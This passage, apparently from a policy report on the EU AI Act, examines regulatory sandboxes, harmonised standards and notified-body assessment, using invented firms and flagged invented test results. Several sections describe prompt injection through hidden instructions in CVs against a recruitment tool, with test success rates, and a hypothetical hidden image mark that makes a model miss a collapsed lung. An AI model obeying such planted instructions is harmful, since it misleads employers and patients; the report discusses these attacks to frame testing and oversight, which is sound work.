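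The pace of frontier releases is another difficulty. OpenAI released three frontier models between April and September 2026, so a frontier developer could replace the underlying model several times during a project as long as Corvel's. Sandboxes better suit products that change slowly, or questions whose answers remain useful after the model changes, such as how to test whether a recruiter can overrule an agent.

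### What an EU-level sandbox could add

Since July 2026, Article 57(3a) has allowed the AI Office to open an EU-level sandbox for the systems it supervises, mainly those whose provider also made the underlying model. The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026) calls the combination of EU-level and national sandboxes a "dual-layer structure".

An AI Office sandbox could test a product and changes to its model together. Corvel could only filter out hidden instructions in CVs before they reached Halden's model, and a national authority could not require Halden to retrain the model for Corvel's project. If Halden brought its own recruitment tool to the AI Office, it could also retrain the model to ignore those instructions, and Halden and the AI Office could compare the two solutions.

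The AI Office would also know more about the model from the start than the French authority supervising Corvel, which would depend largely on what Halden had agreed to share. The AI Office already receives Halden's Model Report, so it could check whether the safeguards described there still work when the model can open documents and use other software. This would be especially useful for agents, which may behave differently once they have tools and a long task.

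Even an EU-level sandbox would be voluntary, and it would give priority to start-ups and other smaller companies. Some small companies make both a general-purpose model and a product, because the threshold for counting as a general-purpose model is low. A frontier developer might have to wait behind them.

The AI Office would also be advising a company it may later have to investigate. If Halden followed the office's guidance in good faith, the office could not fine it for a resulting breach. Halden might argue that this protection extends to fines over the model, because Article 57 refers broadly to "infringements of this Regulation". But the sandbox plan would cover the recruitment tool, so the argument looks weak for separate duties such as evaluating the model for systemic risks.

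As of early December 2026, the AI Office does not appear to have opened this sandbox. When the European Commission proposed the change in November 2025, it expected the Office to open the sandbox "as from 2028". The law gives no date and says only that the Office "may" establish a sandbox. The implementing regulation of November 2026 also uses "may".

It is unclear which sandbox Halden could apply to in the meantime. Article 57(3a) refers to national sandboxes for systems "under their supervision", which seems to exclude Halden's tool. But the preamble to the implementing regulation suggests that any provider covered by the Act should be able to apply to a sandbox.

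### What the pilots have produced

Spain has the most advanced sandbox. It opened in 2025 with 12 high-risk AI systems, according to *AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026), a research note for the European Parliament. The experience helped AESIA, the Spanish AI supervisory agency, publish guidelines in December 2025 on how companies can comply with the Act.

The note does not identify the 12 systems or describe their tests and results. It also mentions no general-purpose model among the participants, although some may have been built on one. The pilot is therefore reasonable evidence that a sandbox can help an authority write guidance, but much weaker evidence that sandboxes find dangerous faults or make products safer.

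Other pilots have tested the procedure more than the products. *AI regulatory sandboxes*, from Germany's Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), describes a simulated sandbox that led to a results document on AI medical devices. A simulation can show where two authorities would give conflicting advice, but not that a particular device is safe. The agency also lists pilots by EUSAiR, a European sandbox project, planned for October 2025 to June 2026 with up to 90 use cases.

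Uuk reports that member states compared their experiences with sandboxes at an AI Board meeting on 18 November 2026. More systematic evidence should follow, because each national authority must publish an annual report, or at least extracts from it, starting a year after its sandbox opens. For a sandbox that opens at the August 2027 deadline, the first report would be due in August 2028.

### Do sandboxes make the rules clearer or weaker?

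The best argument for sandboxes is that they force regulators to apply vague requirements to a real product. Corvel and the authority had to decide whether a gap of two percentage points between men and women was acceptable, and how many manipulated CVs were enough for a test. If the authority publishes its reasoning, other companies can use it. The draft required authorities to publish useful benchmarks and testing tools from sandbox projects. Spain's guidelines show that at least some of what authorities and companies learn in a sandbox can reach companies outside it.

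Supporters can also point to finance, where regulatory sandboxes began in the United Kingdom in 2016. Marcelin cites studies suggesting that sandboxes reduced legal uncertainty and increased venture investment in financial technology, though more investment does not mean safer products. A World Bank report that Marcelin also cites found benefits for regulators, companies and consumers, but warned that extra administration and a lack of resources could outweigh these benefits.

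Some supporters also see sandboxes as a way to simplify regulation. Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, makes this case for a non-binding EU recommendation that covers sandboxes in general and could help build a shared culture of innovation. Member states agreed on the recommendation's common principles in early December 2026. The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026) reports that such sandboxes can include temporary exemptions from specific legal requirements. Sandboxes under the AI Act are stricter because they protect companies from fines but do not remove the requirements a product must meet before sale.

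Critics worry that authorities will be too lenient. Article 57 requires them to use their discretion "with the objective of supporting innovation", and sandboxes depend on companies volunteering. *Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (Ahern, 2025) treats attractiveness to providers as one of three main challenges, alongside capacity and coordination. An authority that often suspended trials or wrote critical exit reports could soon run out of applicants.

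Companies might also choose less stringent sandboxes. Marcelin warns that differences in national resources could lead to this, and the draft did not restrict companies to the sandbox in their own country. The final regulation could strengthen the incentive, because it aims for authorities across the EU to recognise each other's results. An exit report from a lenient authority could then be as useful as one from a strict one.

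So far this is a prediction. Marcelin cites Ahern's finding that Spain was the only member state with a working sandbox in August 2025, so companies had no real choice between authorities then. The Commission has also tried to prevent the problem. Authorities only had to take common templates into account under the draft, but under the final preamble they are expected to use them and to depart from them only where strictly necessary.

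Common templates will make applications and reports more alike, but they may not make the tests equally demanding. One authority could accept 200 manipulated CVs from Corvel while another required 2,000, and both could record the result on the same form. The limited legal effect of an exit report is probably a better safeguard, because a company that chose a lenient sandbox might get a faster conformity assessment, but its product would still have to meet the same requirements.

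## What do the harmonised standards require, and do they cover frontier models?

By early December 2026, only one harmonised standard for the AI Act appears to have gained legal force. It covers how a company manages the quality of its high-risk AI systems, and a company can follow it without showing that any particular model is safe. No harmonised standard covers frontier models, and the Commission does not appear to have requested one.

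### How a standard gains legal force

In May 2023 the Commission asked two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for the AI Act. Their members are the national standards bodies of 34 countries, including some outside the EU. A joint committee called JTC 21 drafts the standards, and experts from companies, universities, public authorities and civil society join it through their national body.

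The European Commission replaced its standardisation request in June 2025 to match the final text of the AI Act. *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) lists ten subjects, all concerning high-risk AI systems: risk management, data, logging, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment.

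Once JTC 21 has a mature draft, the national bodies hold a public enquiry, in which anyone in their country can comment. The members of CEN and CENELEC then normally vote on the final text, and the two organisations publish it. The standard takes effect under the AI Act only after the Commission has reviewed it and published its reference in the Official Journal, which is called citation.

The AI Office's own staff carry out this review, with support from the Commission's Joint Research Centre. The European Commission described their checklist in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Under the checklist, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, its tests should be reproducible, and its requirements should concern the product, not the company's competence or resources. That last criterion fits poorly with a standard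 on quality management, which is mostly about the company, but the Act itself requires providers to manage their resources.

After a harmonised standard is cited, a member state or the European Parliament can still formally object to it. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference.

If the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline or deliver something inadequate, Article 41 lets the Commission write its own "common specifications", which also give a presumption of conformity. In February 2026 the Commission had no plans to do so. It was considering filling the gaps with guidance, which would help companies but not give them the presumption.

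### What the presumption of conformity settles

The European Commission explains that if a product follows a cited standard, the presumption of conformity shifts the burden of proof to public authorities, who must show that the product does not conform.

Suppose Corvel, the imaginary French firm that built a recruitment tool on Halden's model, follows a cited standard on logging. An inspector who thinks the logs are inadequate must show why. Corvel is free to use its own method instead, but it would then have to convince the inspector that the logs are adequate.

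The presumption applies only to the requirements that the standard covers. Each standard must have an annex that matches its clauses to the articles of the Act and lists any relevant requirements it leaves out. Complying with a logging standard would therefore not protect Corvel against a finding that its tool discriminates against women. The inspector could also show that Corvel had not followed the standard properly. Under Article 82, an authority can require a company to deal with a risk from a high-risk system even if the system complies with the Act.

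Nor does the presumption extend to Halden's model, which has its own duties under a different part of the Act.

### What EN 18286 makes a company do

The first harmonised standard is EN 18286:2026, on quality management. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, reports that CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026 and that the Commission's decision citing it took effect on 14 October. The standard covers only one of the ten subjects in the standardisation request, so CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* overstates its effect in saying "This standard changes everything".

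Article 17 of the AI Act requires every provider of a high-risk AI system to have a quality management system, which is a documented set of policies and procedures for complying with the Act consistently. EN 18286 defines quality more narrowly than ISO 9001, the general international standard, which also takes account of what customers expect. Under EN 18286, a recruitment tool that broke the law would be of poor quality even if employers were happy with it.

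CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reproduces part of the October 2025 draft, including its full list of clauses. The final wording may differ, but the draft closely follows the main topics of Article 17.

| Topic in Article 17 | Draft clause | What the provider must have |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy for compliance | 4.4 | A documented choice of how to meet each legal requirement |
| Records | 4.5 | Controlled documents, including evidence of compliance |
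| Accountability | 5 | A quality policy, with assigned roles and authority |
| Resources | 7.1, 7.2 and 9.2 | Adequate resources, competent staff and control of suppliers |
| Design and testing | 8.3 and 8.4 | Procedures for development, verification and validation |
| Data | 8.5 | A strategy for managing data |
| Changes | 9.3 | A procedure for changes to the AI system |
| After sale | 9.4 and 9.5 | Procedures for monitoring the system and reporting serious incidents |

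The draft standard leaves out most of the technical detail. Article 17 requires a risk management system, for example, and the draft has a clause on risks, but the detailed method belongs in a separate standard that JTC 21 is still preparing. Detailed methods for data quality, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity also belong in separate standards that are still being prepared.

The Commission did not request a separate standard for Article 11, on technical documentation. It told CEN and CENELEC to cover the article fully in the other standards, particularly the one on quality management. The draft of that standard, EN 18286, has a clause on product documentation and lists technical documentation among the requirements for which a provider must choose an approach. It can help Corvel put together and maintain the file that Article 11 requires. But the file must also contain test results,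 and a quality management standard cannot be used to determine whether they are good enough.

### One clause, two companies

An auditor could check whether the provider has followed clause 4.4.3.1 of the draft. For each essential requirement, such as robustness, the provider must choose one or more of these approaches: cited harmonised standards, common specifications, other standards, or other technical solutions, including ones it developed itself.

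Suppose no robustness standard is available when Corvel prepares to sell its tool. It chooses its own solution, which is to repeat its sandbox test on 200 CVs and accept the tool if hidden instructions work in no more than 5% of them. They work in six CVs, or 3%. An auditor can check that Corvel chose an approach, gave reasons for it, ran the test and kept the results, so Corvel passes.

A competitor sets its limit at 20%. Hidden instructions work in 38 of its 200 CVs, or 19%, so it also has a documented approach and passes its test. The auditor could object that the clause requires the approach to provide compliance, and that the competitor's does not. But the clause contains no figure to support this, and the competitor could reply that recruiters review every ranking anyway.

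Neither audit would reveal much about how Halden's model behaves. Corvel tested one weakness in one product, and the auditor could check that test from the paperwork alone. If Halden then updated the model, Corvel's result would be out of date until it repeated the test. The practical value of quality management is that the clauses on suppliers and changes should make Corvel notice the update, so that it knows to test again.

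### The standards still in preparation

The December 2025 edition of the European Trade Union Confederation's (ETUC) *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* went through JTC 21's work draft by draft. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft European standard.

| Standard | Subject | Status in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | More than 400 requests for reconsideration under review; draft due that month |
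| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, transparency and human oversight | Public enquiry planned from 23 January 2026 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | Public enquiry planned from 11 February 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Technical details of logging | Enquiry open until 10 February 2026 |
| Datasets and bias | Data quality, and how to measure and treat bias | Working drafts expected by early 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | Security specifications for AI systems | Full redraft after criticism from the Commission |
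| Conformity assessment | Procedures for assessing systems and providers | Public enquiry planned by February 2026 |

All of these dates have now passed, but JTC 21 has often missed its targets. When CEN-CENELEC announced the publication of EN 18286, it still said that standards "will support" risk management, cybersecurity and logging.

EN 18286 was cited almost nine months after its public enquiry closed on 22 January 2026. At that pace, another standard would have to finish its public enquiry by about mid-March 2027 to be ready for 2 December 2027, when the requirements for sensitive uses such as recruitment begin to apply. Companies would need the standard earlier, because they have to design and test their products before that date. The Commission may also have to extend its request, which expires on 28 February 2027.

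### Who chooses the pass mark?

So far, the provider mostly decides how to measure an AI system's accuracy. The Commission's request calls for standards under which providers "select, declare, and reliably measure" their accuracy metrics and levels. The request defines accuracy as how well a system performs the task it was designed for, so the share of correct answers is only one possible measure. The standards may set specific metrics for certain kinds of system, but only "where justified".

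The available drafts take the same approach. Draft EN 18286 defines a quality objective as a measurable goal that the provider sets. JTC 21's draft on computer vision and a related international draft on language systems explain how to choose, apply and interpret evaluation methods. ETUC's descriptions of them mention no minimum scores.

A universal threshold would make little sense, because an error rate acceptable in a tool that sorts job applications could be disastrous in one that reads cancer scans. The request states that standards cannot account for every intended purpose and calls for a range of technical options from which companies can choose.

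But this makes it harder to satisfy the Commission's checklist, because JTC 21 has to leave no room for arbitrary choices while writing rules for products it has never seen. When about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, one of their main criticisms was about the level of detail in the technical requirements. The standards will probably resemble the code of practice, in which Halden chooses its own risk tiers. Corvel will have to explain and document its limit, and an authority will have to decide whether the explanation is good enough.

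### Why the standards are late

CEN and CENELEC were originally supposed to finish the standards by April 2025. The Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a set of slides from the standards bodies, gives August 2026 as the new deadline. The revised request gives 31 August 2025, but that is only ten weeks after the Commission adopted it, so August 2026 is more plausible.

The slides give three reasons for the delay: the standards are technically complex and the first of their kind, consensus takes time, and many of the experts who joined had never drafted a standard. At JTC 21's meeting in November 2025, Commission officials largely blamed a shortage of technical expertise. These explanations are compatible. About 200 people registered for that meeting, but a large committee can still have too few people who understand both machine learning and how to draft standards.

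Some of the delay also arose because JTC 21 could not adopt ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard for managing AI. The Commission ruled it unsuitable for Article 17 because its concept of risk and overall purpose are different. The draft of EN 18286 defines risk as the probability and severity of harm, including interference with people's fundamental rights. A company certified to ISO/IEC 42001 may therefore have useful procedures in place, but the certificate gives it no presumption of conformity.

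In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* explains that a small group of already active experts would finish the six most delayed drafts. If the public enquiry on a draft was positive, CEN and CENELEC could skip the formal vote and publish it. JTC 21 would then deal with the comments from the enquiry in the next version of the standard.

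CEN-CENELEC argues that the process remains open because the working groups can still comment on each draft and everyone can take part in the enquiry. It calls the measures exceptional and temporary. But postponing the comments could leave known flaws in a published standard. Suppose a consumer group points out during the enquiry that a test for bias ignores disabled applicants. JTC 21 could publish the standard anyway, and if the Commission cited it, companies could rely on the flawed test until the next version replaced it. The Commission's review would be an important safeguard, but under the new timetable it takes place before the public enquiry, and so before anyone has raised the objection. The Commission could still refuse to cite the standard afterwards, but that would cause more delay.

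### Who writes the standards, and who can watch?

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 that the public could not see who belonged to JTC 21, whose interests they represented or what they said in meetings (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*). The group also argued that large technology companies dominated the work. It wanted the Commission to apply rules like those for its own expert groups and to make consultants name their clients.

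Secrecy matters more because harmonised standards form part of EU law, as the EU's Court of Justice has held. In 2024 the court also found an overriding public interest in their disclosure. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, noted that these standards also involve broader choices about how far people's rights should be protected.

The Commission replied that the ruling applies only once it has cited a standard. It argued that drafts and minutes have no legal effect, and that disclosing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. It also said it had no list of the experts' employers, because the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. Strict rules on conflicts of interest would exclude the companies that build AI systems, and with them much of the necessary expertise.

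In an answer the Commission attached, CEN and CENELEC cited their internal rules, under which working documents should stay within the organisations involved. They also said they had done more than usual to inform the public, with a website for JTC 21 and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers. The newsletter is informative about progress but doesn't cover who argued for what.

On industry influence, the Commission cited a survey of JTC 21's members in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts together made up more than half. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, partly because the results are on a platform that requires a login. An "independent" expert could also be a consultant with technology companies as clients, and the complainant wanted to know about such ties. Nor does a headcount show who has time to attend every meeting and write the text.

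There is better evidence that other groups have some influence. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller companies, leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The trade union confederation leads the group on inclusiveness. The EU also helps such organisations pay for their standards work. The consumer organisation ANEC, for example, receives about €1.4 million a year on average for all its standards work, including work unrelated to AI.

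Anjinho accepted that the Commission had clarified its role and its efforts to include different groups. But in April 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* described access to agendas, minutes and membership lists as an unresolved problem and asked what legal means the Commission had to demand more openness. The case record, which includes the reply from the European Commission (2026), shows she closed the case on 25 November without finding maladministration. Two days later, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced that she had nevertheless asked the Commission to make the process more transparent.

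The finding that the Commission did not break the rules of good administration covered only the Commission's conduct, not whether JTC 21 is balanced. Without a public list of affiliations, outsiders can neither confirm nor rule out that large companies dominate it.

### Would a standard for frontier models help?

The Act allows standardisation requests to cover the duties of model providers "as applicable", according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*, which shows the text before the July 2026 amendments. The article also tells the Commission to request work on the energy-efficient development of general-purpose models, but even that is not among the ten subjects of the existing request.

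Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* that the Commission wants to see how the code of practice works before deciding on standards for AI models. He also reported that companies could lack legal certainty until at least 2030. The Commission could not easily use common specifications instead, because Article 41 requires it to request a standard first.

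The existing standards are still relevant to frontier developers when they sell high-risk products. If Halden launched its own recruitment tool, it would need a quality management system, as Corvel does, and could use EN 18286 to set one up. The standard would cover Halden's procedures for the tool, but not whether the underlying model could help someone build a weapon.

International standards work has been of limited help so far. By December 2025 the joint AI committee of ISO and IEC, the two main international standards organisations, had approved amendments that add generative AI to its standards on terminology and machine learning. It was also working on methods for evaluating language systems and statistical methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks. These could help evaluators use the same terms and avoid poor statistics, but none appears to cover dangerous capabilities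 or loss of control. The case of ISO/IEC 42001 also shows that the Commission will not accept an international standard automatically.

A European standard for models would appeal to companies because following it would give them a presumption of conformity, which the code doesn't provide. If Halden's tests followed the standard, the AI Office would have to show what was wrong with them. Smaller developers might benefit most, since they have fewer lawyers to argue that their own methods are adequate.

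The obvious problem with harmonised standards is that they take so long to produce. Almost three and a half years passed between the first request and the citation of EN 18286, even though it covers quality management, a subject on which companies have decades of experience. Frontier models change so quickly that a detailed test for hacking ability could become too easy before the Commission cited it.

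A standard might also require less than the code. The code uses "state of the art" to mean ahead of best practice, but in the Commission's standardisation request it means what is "accepted as good practice in technology", which need not include research that is still experimental. Many methods for testing frontier models are still experimental. If a future request for models repeated this definition, JTC 21 could leave out the newest and most demanding tests, and a company that followed the standard would still benefit from the presumption of conformity.

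The Commission therefore has good reason to wait before standardising the tests themselves, but less reason to delay standards for things that change slowly, such as how to report an evaluation, describe the version tested or record how much access an outside evaluator had. A common format would make it easier to compare Halden's biological tests with a rival's and would not become obsolete with the next model.

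## What does a notified body examine?

A notified body examines a company's quality management and the technical evidence for a particular AI system, and it can test the system directly if that evidence is weak. Few systems need its approval. When a company builds a product on another firm's frontier model, the notified body can test how the product behaves but may not get access to the model's inner workings.

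### Which systems need an outside assessor?

Article 43 of the AI Act sets the conformity assessment procedure according to a system's purpose or the product it belongs to, regardless of how capable the underlying model is.

| Type of AI system | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Biometric systems (Annex III, point 1) | The provider, if it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications; otherwise a notified body |
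| The other seven areas in Annex III, such as education and employment | The provider |
| High-risk systems under the product laws in Section A of Annex I, such as those on medical devices, lifts and toys | Whoever the product law requires, usually a notified body |
| Systems under the laws in Section B of Annex I, such as those on cars, aircraft and, since July 2026, machinery | Whoever the product law requires, once it includes requirements for AI |
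| All other AI systems | Nobody |

The biometric category covers systems that identify people at a distance, sort them by sensitive traits or infer their emotions. Every provider of these systems will need outside assessment unless the Commission cites more standards before December 2027. Osborne Clarke's marked-up text shows that a market surveillance authority replaces the notified body for systems that police, immigration or asylum authorities will use.

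Corvel, the French firm whose recruitment tool falls in one of the other seven areas, could hire a private auditor, but the auditor's report would not be a certificate under the Act. The Commission can require outside assessment in these areas without a new law, after considering how well self-assessment works and whether there are enough notified bodies.

An AI system that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, is high-risk only if the product law requires outside assessment. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, matched each type of product to the procedures in these laws. They work at Germany's national accreditation body, which checks the competence of assessors. They found that the classification does not depend on any danger that AI adds, so a product that needed no outside assessment before does not usually become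 high-risk when an AI safety component is added.

Their most serious example is custom-made medical devices, most of which medical device law exempts from outside assessment. Custom-made software that informs life-or-death treatment decisions can therefore fall outside the high-risk requirements altogether. The July 2026 amendments did not close this gap.

Some product laws, such as the one on toys, let a manufacturer avoid outside assessment by following harmonised standards. If the product contains a high-risk AI system, the manufacturer can do this only if it also follows standards or common specifications that cover all the Act's requirements for such systems. The EU's amending regulation confirms that adding high-risk AI to a product does not by itself force the manufacturer to use a notified body. As more AI standards gain legal force, fewer biometric systems and regulated products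 may need outside assessment.

### The provider's own check

Annex VI describes the internal procedure, which the provider completes without needing anyone's approval. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17, compares the technical documentation with the Act's requirements, and confirms that its development process and its plans for monitoring the product match that documentation.

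Corvel would therefore decide for itself whether a test with 200 manipulated CVs was demanding enough. A market surveillance authority could disagree, but probably only after employers had started using the tool. Jacobs and colleagues also point out that Annex VI has no equivalent of a notified body's repeated audits.

Self-assessment is much cheaper, and a provider usually knows its system better than an outsider does. It works well when the provider wants to find faults, but gives much less protection when the provider would rather not look for them.

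### What a notified body can demand

The European Commission's *Annex VII* page sets out the procedure for outside assessment. The assessor starts by reviewing documents and can ask for more if the documents leave doubts.

| Evidence | When the notified body can get it | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management system | Always | Whether the company has procedures for testing, suppliers, changes and incidents |
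| Technical documentation | Always | How the system works, and how the company tested it |
| Training, validation and test data | Where relevant and necessary | Missing groups of people, wrong labels, or test cases that were also in the training data |
| Further evidence or tests by the provider | When the assessor needs them for a proper assessment | Performance in conditions that the company left out |
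| The notified body's own tests | When the provider's tests do not satisfy it | Whether the company's results hold up |
| The trained model and its parameters | After all other reasonable means have failed, on a reasoned request | Faults that are hard to find from outside |

Annex IV of the Act requires the technical documentation to include test logs, signed and dated test reports, accuracy figures for particular groups of people, and an explanation of why the chosen performance measures are suitable. The documentation must also describe any pre-trained system from another company and how the provider used or modified it.

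A notified body may run its own tests, and sometimes it must. If the provider's tests do not satisfy it, it "shall itself directly carry out adequate tests, as appropriate". For example, an assessor that doubted a face recognition company's accuracy figures could not just note its doubts and issue the certificate.

Team-NB's *European Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a position paper from an association of notified bodies for medical devices, adds source code to the list. This seems to be a mistake. The provision the paper cites, Article 74(13), gives market surveillance authorities access to source code, and Annex VII mentions only the models and their parameters.

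If the system meets the requirements, the notified body issues a certificate, valid for up to four years for the uses in Annex III and up to five for regulated products. Otherwise, the notified body must refuse the certificate and give detailed reasons. A provider whose training data falls short must retrain the system before applying again. After certification, the notified body periodically audits the provider and can enter the places where the provider designs and tests its systems. It can also repeat tests.

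### The dispute over regulated products

The original Article 43(3) gave assessors of regulated products the powers over data, tests and models, but did not require them to assess the company's quality management, and some product laws do not require this either. Jacobs and colleagues consider this a serious gap for AI, because an assessor learns little from a single inspection of a system that may change after sale or whose behaviour is hard to predict. The assessor also needs to know how the company would notice and respond to a problem.

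In November 2025, the Commission proposed adding the quality assessment but deleting the powers over data, tests and models. Jacobs and colleagues warned that this would reverse the problem. For products whose own law relies on quality assurance alone, an assessor could have approved the company's procedures without anyone outside the company testing the AI.

BSI (2026), a certification company that includes a notified body, also asked legislators to restore the deleted powers. It argued that assessors would no longer be allowed to review or test datasets, so they could miss bias and gaps in the data. BSI has a commercial interest because it sells these assessments. It also slightly overstated its claim, since medical device law already lets an assessor demand further tests. But the objection was reasonable, because most of the product laws predate the AI Act and were not designed for training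 data.

The main argument for a lighter procedure is that manufacturers should not have to prove the same thing twice. The amending regulation lists duplicate assessment, testing and documentation among the burdens it is meant to reduce, and it moved machinery to separate rules partly because of overlaps.

For the products that stayed, the final text (in the Future of Life Institute's copy) keeps the powers over data, tests and models and adds the assessment of quality management, including the follow-up audits. This part of the AI Act is now stricter than in either the original or the Commission's proposal, although the new law was meant to simplify the Act. The Commission can still waive individual requirements where a product law gives equivalent protection.

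### A medical device built on a frontier model

Kestrin, an imaginary Danish company, makes software that reads chest X-rays and moves those showing a likely collapsed lung to the top of a radiologist's queue. The software sends each image to Halden's frontier model, and Kestrin adds its own instructions, checks and user interface. Medical device law requires outside assessment for software like this, so the system is high-risk. Kestrin applies to a notified body in September 2028. All the test results are invented.

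Kestrin reports that its software flagged 188 of 200 collapsed lungs, or 94%. The assessor finds two weaknesses in the test. All the images came from fixed X-ray machines, although intensive care units often use portable ones. Many also came from a public collection, so Halden's model may have been trained on them and their diagnoses.

Kestrin cannot settle the second point. Halden must tell companies that build on its model what type of data it used and where the data came from, but it does not have to list every image. The assessor can examine all of Kestrin's own data, but Kestrin has no copy of Halden's training data.

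The assessor therefore asks for a new test on 100 collapsed lungs, using images that portable machines took after Halden finished training the model. The software flags only 81. Kestrin adds a step that corrects the contrast of portable images, and the software then flags 91. The assessor repeats the test with 100 images of its own, and the software flags 89.

That last step may be difficult. Team-NB calls the supply of independent, well-documented datasets a critical challenge for notified bodies. Hospitals cannot freely share patients' scans, and if an assessor used the same 100 images for every applicant, companies would soon learn what was in them.

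### What the assessor can see of Halden's model

The assessor can see how the model answers within Kestrin's software. Anything more depends mainly on what Halden gives Kestrin.

Halden must give every company that builds on its model some basic facts, such as the model's architecture, number of parameters and accepted inputs. For high-risk systems, the written agreement under Article 25(4) must also cover the technical access and other help that Kestrin needs to comply with the Act. Article 25(4) has explicitly mentioned suppliers of AI models since July 2026.

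A good agreement might give Kestrin a list of known problems with medical images, 60 days' notice of updates and a test account that the assessor could also use. But the paragraph leaves the details to the two companies, and Kestrin is a small customer. Kestrin could insist that the law entitles it to what it needs, but Halden has no obligation to accept it as a customer. The AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for contracts with suppliers, which could help companies like Kestrin.

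The duties are more specific if a company turns a finished AI system into a high-risk one, for example by adapting Halden's chatbot to read X-rays. Under the amended Article 25(2), Halden would have to provide sufficient technical documentation, describe known limitations and ways the system fails, and give targeted access for testing. Halden can avoid these duties by clearly specifying that customers must not turn the chatbot into a high-risk system. Many developers would probably do this, because adding a sentence to their terms of use would cost less than supporting every medical start-up.

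It is unclear whether the assessor could demand Halden's weights as a last resort. Annex VII gives it access to the trained models "of the AI system" but does not specify what happens if another company holds them. On the most natural reading, the assessor must ask Kestrin for them, but Kestrin does not have them. If the assessor could not reach a conclusion without the weights, it could refuse the certificate, which would hurt Kestrin badly but barely affect Halden.

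If a market surveillance authority cannot finish an investigation because it lacks information about a general-purpose model, it can ask the AI Office. The Office must respond within 30 days with whatever information it considers relevant. The Act gives notified bodies no such right, although they might need the same information before the product reaches patients.

The missing access does little harm when assessing Kestrin's main claim. An assessor would learn more about whether the software finds collapsed lungs by testing it on a hundred new X-rays than by examining billions of parameters. The missing access is a bigger problem for claims about rare failures or deliberate attacks. An assessor who suspected that a hidden mark on an image could make the model ignore a collapsed lung would be unlikely to find that mark through ordinary tests.

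### When the model changes after certification

Kestrin receives its certificate in January 2029. In March, Halden announces that it will retire the certified version of the model in 60 days.

The Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that was not foreseen in the first assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Team-NB asked for guidance on the term because people in the industry already disagree about what counts as a "significant change" under medical device law.

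Annex VII gives a clearer procedure for biometric systems. The provider must report any change that could affect compliance, and the notified body decides whether to add a supplement to the certificate or start a new assessment. Article 43(3) does not extend this procedure to regulated products, so Kestrin follows medical device law instead, which also requires the notified body to approve changes that could affect safety or performance.

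Suppose the new version is better at most tasks but flags only 84 of the 100 portable images, down from 91. Kestrin clearly has to involve the notified body. If it had flagged 92, Kestrin would have had only a weak argument that nothing important had changed, because its earlier tests for bias and manipulated images were also run on the old model.

Kestrin could try to plan for updates. The Act does not treat a change as a substantial modification if the provider foresaw it in the first assessment, and the provider can describe such changes in the technical documentation. Kestrin could write that it will adopt a new version of Halden's model only if the version passes a fixed set of tests. But the documentation must also describe the system's performance after the change, and nobody can do that in detail for a model that does not exist yet. Advance planning therefore suits small, predictable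 updates much better than a new frontier model.

Changes that Halden doesn't announce are harder to deal with. Halden might adjust a safety filter to block more medical images, and Kestrin's software would behave differently even though Kestrin had changed nothing. Regular checks would help only if they included enough cases. In a check with 20 known collapsed lungs, Kestrin would expect the software to flag about 18 at a rate of 91% and about 17 at a rate of 84%. Kestrin could easily mistake that difference for chance.

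A certificate for a medical device can last five years, and Halden may replace its model several times in that period. Kestrin's best protection is probably a contract that keeps one version of the model available for several years. Halden may charge a lot for that, and Kestrin would miss out on improvements, including better security.

### When the AI Office is responsible

When a high-risk system in the AI Office's remit needs outside assessment, the new Article 75(1e) makes the Office responsible for that assessment. The provider applies to the Commission and pays the notified body that carries it out.

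The Commission proposed only that it "may" use notified bodies. BSI argued that this left too much open, including how the Commission would choose between notified bodies and whether a successful assessment would lead to a CE marking. It also doubted that the AI Office had the resources to assess complex systems itself. The final text makes the use of notified bodies compulsory and allows the Commission to withdraw the work from one that performs badly, but it still contains no criteria for choosing one.

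This procedure will rarely apply, because the AI Office does not supervise AI in regulated products. It will mainly cover biometric systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model, and those on very large online platforms or search engines. Even these may not need outside assessment once the necessary standards exist.

Halden would need it if, for example, the company sold a voice assistant designed to infer from callers' voices whether they were angry or distressed. The notified body would examine how accurately the assistant recognised emotions and whether it worked equally well for different accents. The notified body would have an advantage over Kestrin's assessor, because Halden has the weights and could hand them over if the body had exhausted its other options.

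### Can an assessor be independent of the company that pays it?

A provider pays for the assessment and can normally choose any suitable notified body. A strict assessor therefore risks losing customers to a more lenient one. External evaluators of frontier models can face the same pressure, because the code of practice allows companies to choose and pay them.

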